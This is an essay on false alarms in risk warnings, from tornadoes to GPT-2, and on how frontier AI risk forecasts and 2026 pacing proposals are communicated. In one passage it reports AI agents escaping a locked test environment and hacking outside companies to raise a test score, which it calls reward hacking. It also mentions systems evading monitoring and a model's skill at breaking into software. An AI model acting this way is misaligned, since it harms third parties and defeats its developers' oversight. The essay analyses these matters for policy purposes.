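### Tornadoes, icy roads and volcanoes

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings, because forecasters issue a great many and people soon find out whether a tornado came. Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. People's behaviour follows the true rate of false warnings in their area even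 though their impressions of that rate do not, which suggests that asking people whether they still trust a warning is a poor way to predict whether they will obey it.

Places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that researchers cannot measure, so experiments are a useful check. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, over a series of trials, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a computer aid, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that more false alarms made them less willing to follow the advice. The effect was only moderate, and warnings worked best when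 they included a probability.

Volcanoes are a closer comparison because large eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* mentions a 1976 evacuation that people later judged justified even though the feared eruption never came. By contrast, failures to warn before eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. In the cost–loss rule, M may be larger than T when disasters are rare and severe. But these are a few well-known cases, and people may have forgotten many unnecessary evacuations. The same researchers note that people lose the most trust when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that repeatedly fail.

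These results apply only partly to AI. A family in Oklahoma can learn from dozens of warnings that come from one weather service and are proved right or wrong within hours. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree, seldom have a deadline, and may take decades to prove right or wrong. Someone who distrusts Musk because of his ten-year limit may also distrust Stuart Russell, who set none.

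Another difference is that AI systems are more powerful this year than last, while tornadoes are not, so a harmless model is weaker evidence about the next model than a quiet storm season is about the next season. Precautions can also prevent the harm itself. Sheltering from a tornado does not stop it, so people can see afterwards that the warning was right. But programmers repaired old software before the year 2000, and because the repairs worked, the warnings about the millennium bug looked foolish.

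By 2016, sceptics were already citing past false alarms, and Karnofsky had met people who thought AI researchers' old mistakes were a reason to discount their current forecasts heavily. He accepted that researchers had been far too optimistic in at least one period before the mid-1970s, and thought he might well have believed them at the time. But he found that they had been fairly cautious since then, so he saw little extra reason in their record to dismiss their current views. That is a generous view of the 1980s, when companies badly oversold expert systems, although those sales claims were different from researchers' dated forecasts.

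### Did OpenAI cry wolf over GPT-2?

The usual example of a false alarm about AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. The company released a small version and withheld the full one. Many people remember OpenAI as having called the model "too dangerous to release".

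Those words do not appear in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the full model, and said it could imagine people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts or spam. It did not mention extinction or loss of control. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to give them time to discuss what they should publish.

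The reaction was hostile. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a widely used deep-learning library, was among those who called the decision irresponsible fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Etzioni, whose institute had held back the largest versions of a similar model called Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

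OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the pauses were meant to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist might. By then more than five other groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

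By November researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But this was a demonstration, and OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know about every threat.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back after five years in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use was churning out low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. The Decoder says the feared harms "never materialized". The two accounts are compatible if The Decoder means the nine months before the full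 release. Clark gives no figures on misuse, and he has his own reputation to consider, though he uses the essay mainly to criticise his earlier judgement.

He thinks OpenAI got the timing wrong because its staff asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Very few malicious groups had that much skill, and misuse spread only when companies made the technology simple enough for anyone to use. He also regrets that OpenAI did not run an experiment for each danger it named. It had tested whether readers believed synthetic news, but had nothing similar to support its claim about impersonation.

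Clark suspects that holding the model back even encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. He gives Grover as an example, which is odd, because OpenAI had praised Grover's developers for adopting a staged release themselves. His point about cost is stronger. He roughly estimates that training such a model cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, so no company could have kept the ability to itself for long.

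Unlike the boy who cried wolf, OpenAI did not lie. It described a real kind of misuse, admitted its doubts and took a precaution that delayed other researchers by nine months at most. But other groups were able to build the model, so the precaution could achieve little, and even a small loss of trust could outweigh the benefit. OpenAI had hedged its forecast properly but still misjudged the effect of raising the alarm. Refusing to release a model is a dramatic act, and people remembered it long after they had forgotten the qualifications.

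The harm from false alarms became visible in 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic had far more evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after Anthropic released the model more widely with safeguards, the AI critic Gary Marcus still compared the episode to GPT-2 and accused the company of playing the media "like a fiddle".

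The wider release is weak evidence for that accusation, because Anthropic had said in April that it would release models of this class once it had developed safeguards. Some people still looked at the evidence despite remembering GPT-2. The developer Simon Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but said of Mythos, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted."

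## Communicating frontier risk forecasts today

Simon Willison could judge Anthropic's caution about Mythos Preview by what the model had done, whereas nobody in 2014 could judge a warning about superintelligence that way. Many of the people who warn about AI now also sell it, and forecasters speak of months or a few years instead of decades.

Some of the older advice is therefore less useful now. Holden Karnofsky's quiet field-building takes years, and if AI transforms research in 2027, a doctoral student who starts that year will graduate too late to help. Nick Bostrom had to persuade people that he was not a crank, but nobody could accuse him of promoting a product.

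### What the new warnings leave out

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described this behavior, called reward hacking, ten years earlier, using a hypothetical cleaning robot as an example. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden".

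A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The launch-day list, as copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI would advance too fast for people "to understand or control the resulting systems" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development.

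The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they disagreed among themselves, so the statement appealed for the same reason as the 2015 open letter. But the 2015 letter mentioned only "potential pitfalls", while this time senior executives signed a sentence about losing control.

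One of them was Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems* and now Anthropic's chief executive. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

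Other warnings differ in what they ask for. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, and CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that it had over 50,000 signatories. In November 2026 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits on AI development. That month *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new dates from the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose widely read scenario appeared in April 2025.

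| Warning | How likely? | How bad? | How soon? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a prohibition, 2025 | No figure | No description | No date | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | "A real risk" | AI that people cannot understand or control | Companies are close to automating AI research | Develop tools for slowing down |
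| Amodei, November 2026 | "Very small" with the right choices | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | AI may soon be able to build its successors unaided | Pass laws on testing, outside evaluators and speed limits |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | No figure | AI that developers cannot adequately monitor | Major advances in training conceivable "as soon as 2027" | Agree on limits that no developer will cross until monitoring improves |
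| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Companies "not on track" to align an AI that can replace their researchers | "An extremely bad position" | Probably 2027 | Pause, then negotiate an international agreement |

In 2014 the shortest warnings described an extreme harm and gave no advice. Today's warnings give much better advice, but still mostly describe the likelihood of harm in words rather than numbers. Amodei's phrase is the most puzzling for a legislator, because he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small" without saying in that passage how large they are under present choices. To decide whether a law is worth its cost, a legislator needs to know how much the right choices would reduce the risks.

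The phrase also hides a disagreement about how long a slowdown has to be. Lifland, a member of the *AI 2027* group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require a deal with China. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserted AI could go well instead of arguing for it.

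Critics could examine his advice more closely because it had numbers in it. Amodei wanted the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. Anthropic would start with 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
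|---|---|---|
| 14 days, for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they show readers how short a delay the proposal would bring. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 km/h after reading about the 14 days.

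### OpenAI's curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, based his warning on a measurement. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its log-perplexity shows how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = average of −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. According to a summary of Pachocki's post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

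METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

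This is a much better reason for urgency than a remark about demons, and outsiders can check the arithmetic. But nobody knows what a model that scores 0.70 will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI also measured the score on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact.

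The score also omits the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same score from the first stage but rated 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. A limit on log-perplexity could therefore lead companies to put more effort into the later stage, which has safety problems of its own. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own curve and gave three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit.

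Companies could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and so predicted ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing.

Pachocki's proposal resembles the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never exist for AGI. If the companies agreed on a number beforehand, they would all know to stop when it was reached, and nobody would have to be the first to look frightened. Choosing the number is difficult because one set too low would give a warning only after the danger had begun, while one set too high would cause a false alarm and make the next limit harder to agree on.

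### How a scenario became a prediction

*AI 2027* gave probabilities, but many readers never learned them. Its scenario describes AI taking over AI research during 2027, the year its team thought most likely. Several newspapers took this to mean the team was confident about 2027. When the team published a new forecasting model, The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity".

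A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be much earlier than the median, the year by which AGI has an even chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 25 per cent in 2027, 10 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 45 per cent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 65 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. A reporter who compares the most likely year from an old forecast with the median from a new one will see a delay even if the probabilities have not changed.

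AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains about this mistake, though the group admitted that it had not displayed its medians very prominently. It listed the past forecasts of two authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, who formerly worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised them in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the whole group did so again in November:

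| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | About 18 months earlier |
| November 2026 | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, across the group | The same |

Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecast dates later and then earlier as the evidence changed, and explained why each time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they also assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as it predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

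But the size of the last change is a reason to be cautious about relying on their probabilities. In August the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they concluded from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by then. Their November dates depend heavily on that one report, and METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

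Presenting a forecast as a scenario can also mislead readers about what is likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that he and his co-authors tried to describe what they thought most likely on the main questions, then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. They gave perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. Even if a story had ten independent details that were each 80 per cent likely, the chance of all ten coming true would be only about 11 per cent. Yet people remember a story because of its details. Readers of *AI 2027* could picture a loss of control much more easily than readers of a probability distribution, but were more likely to mistake one possible course of events for the expected one.

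### Warnings from people who sell AI

People were worried about AI before the leading AI companies existed, so those companies could not have invented the danger to make their products sound powerful, as some people think. Katja Grace, who later ran the surveys of AI researchers, tried to contact Yudkowsky about his concerns in 2008. The next year she stayed with people who shared them, and found about twenty around the southern end of San Francisco Bay. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Grace belonged to this community, so she is not a neutral witness, but Bostrom's early papers and the Singularity Institute's founding date are evidence that doesn't depend on her memory.

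Her history cannot show why a company repeats the warning now. Its chief executive may believe the warning, see an advantage in it, or both. Amodei's work on AI risk in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, is good evidence that he believed in the danger then, but weaker evidence about whether the laws he favours would also help his company.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, thinks they would. In September he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). After Amodei's second essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, cited in AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors.

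Sacks's point about permission is partly right, and Anthropic conceded this by adopting its own waiting period. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. The employees made this argument in July, and it is why they asked for government help.

The charge of capture is easier to assess one rule at a time, by asking who would pay for it:

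- **Compulsory risk assessments and audits** cost a large company a small share of its revenue and a startup a large one. They could protect Anthropic from new rivals, unless the law exempts small developers.
- **A waiting period** applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back the leaders and gives others time to catch up.
- **Government power to block a model** could hurt anyone, and would help whichever company had the most influence over the officials using it.

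Amodei's package is therefore neither clearly self-serving nor clearly a sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters in noting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of motives, but it suggests that investors did not expect the plan, including its 14-day promise, to cost Anthropic much.

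A statement is better evidence of sincerity when it goes against the speaker's interests. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. A company that cared only about profit would have had a reason to keep the scores secret, but also a reason to release them, since a chart of accelerating progress is good advertising.

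AI company leaders who warn about risk now face suspicion from several directions. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) told readers of the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". On the left, Noah (2026) wrote in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that President Trump was foolish to think no regulation was necessary, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to devise the solution. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Axios described AI leaders as "a monumental political liability" (Curi, 2026). In December, it reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day, under a headline that described them as begging (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

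In 2014, critics faulted the best-known people warning about AI for not building it. The builders now give the warnings, and critics object that they profit from the technology. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work are the most promising alternative source of warnings, because they know what the builders know and do not profit from sales. METR's report on Anthropic influenced the *AI 2027* forecasters more than anything a chief executive had said. Amodei wants the law to require such access, and Lifland agrees, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else.

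### Resilience as an alternative message

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different message in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but expect how fast people and organisations change to matter more than those abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

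This message has a practical advantage over one that depends on a date. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is useful whether AI researchers become redundant in 2027 or 2047, so nobody will call preparing for one a false alarm. The message also gives people something to do about familiar dangers rather than extinction, which came last when researchers tested which messages Americans found most compelling.

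This argument has the same weakness as the White House's 2016 claim that the same policies would suffice whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. Stronger hospitals help against criminals and against an AI system that escapes from a test, but they help much less if a system can defeat most defences. Kapoor and colleagues can reasonably reply that no system has become that capable and that none may ever do so, but someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance will want other precautions as well. Resilience is also compatible with a slowdown, since Altman was describing a slowdown meant to build resilience when he spoke of giving society time to harden.

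### A vague warning rewritten

Even a company's official forecast can be ambiguous. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to turn this into a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50 per cent, but Anthropic's leaders had at other times used words such as "could", which suggest a lower one. The researcher put Anthropic's probability at about 50 per cent and his own at 6 per cent.

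He then listed what powerful AI should be able to do, including automating AI research almost completely, and proposed that the prediction be judged false if AI obviously could do none of those things by the start of July 2027. He also wanted Anthropic to publish intermediate predictions so that people could start checking before it was too late to change their plans.

The employees' statement can be treated in the same way. Their "real risk" of AI outrunning human control has no date or threshold, and someone could argue that the July hacking incident had already fulfilled it. One possible rewriting follows. The definition of automated research comes from Lifland and colleagues, but the probabilities are invented and do not represent anyone's view:

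| Part of the forecast | Wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | No government or group of companies deliberately slows frontier AI before 2028 |
| Ability | There is a 50 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2027, some company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Harm | If that happens, there is a 10 per cent chance that by the end of 2029 an AI system acting against its developer's instructions will cause at least $100 billion of damage |
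| Evidence for a higher figure | By July 2027, outside evaluators find that AI has tripled the pace of AI research, or that systems regularly evade monitoring |
| Evidence for a lower figure | By July 2027, AI has less than doubled the pace, or evaluators catch nearly all the sabotage they ask test systems to attempt |
| Action | Require a 90-day wait before a much more capable model helps to build the next one, and review the rule at the end of 2028 |

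Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 5 per cent chance of the disaster by this route. Readers can now accept one part and disagree with another. For example, Kapoor and colleagues might accept roughly the first probability but reject the second, while Häggström might accept both but find the action far too weak.

A legislator can also estimate what the action is worth. If the 90-day wait cut the chance of harm after automation from 10 per cent to 9, the overall risk would fall by half a percentage point. If the harm would cost $100 billion, the wait would save $500 million on average, and the legislator could compare that with the cost of delaying useful products. People would probably argue most about the estimated drop from 10 per cent to 9, and they should, because they could not have that argument from the original statement.

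A forecast that assumes governments won't slow AI down can't be tested if they do. Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding a second forecast for the case in which the slowdown happens. Newspapers can still print "5 per cent chance of disaster" without either condition, just as reporters ignored the medians in *AI 2027*. Putting the condition and the probability in the same short sentence would at least make them harder to separate.

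More than a thousand people could never have agreed on those two probabilities, but the employees could have kept their common text and let each signatory add a personal estimate. Seventy signatories left public comments beside their signatures anyway.
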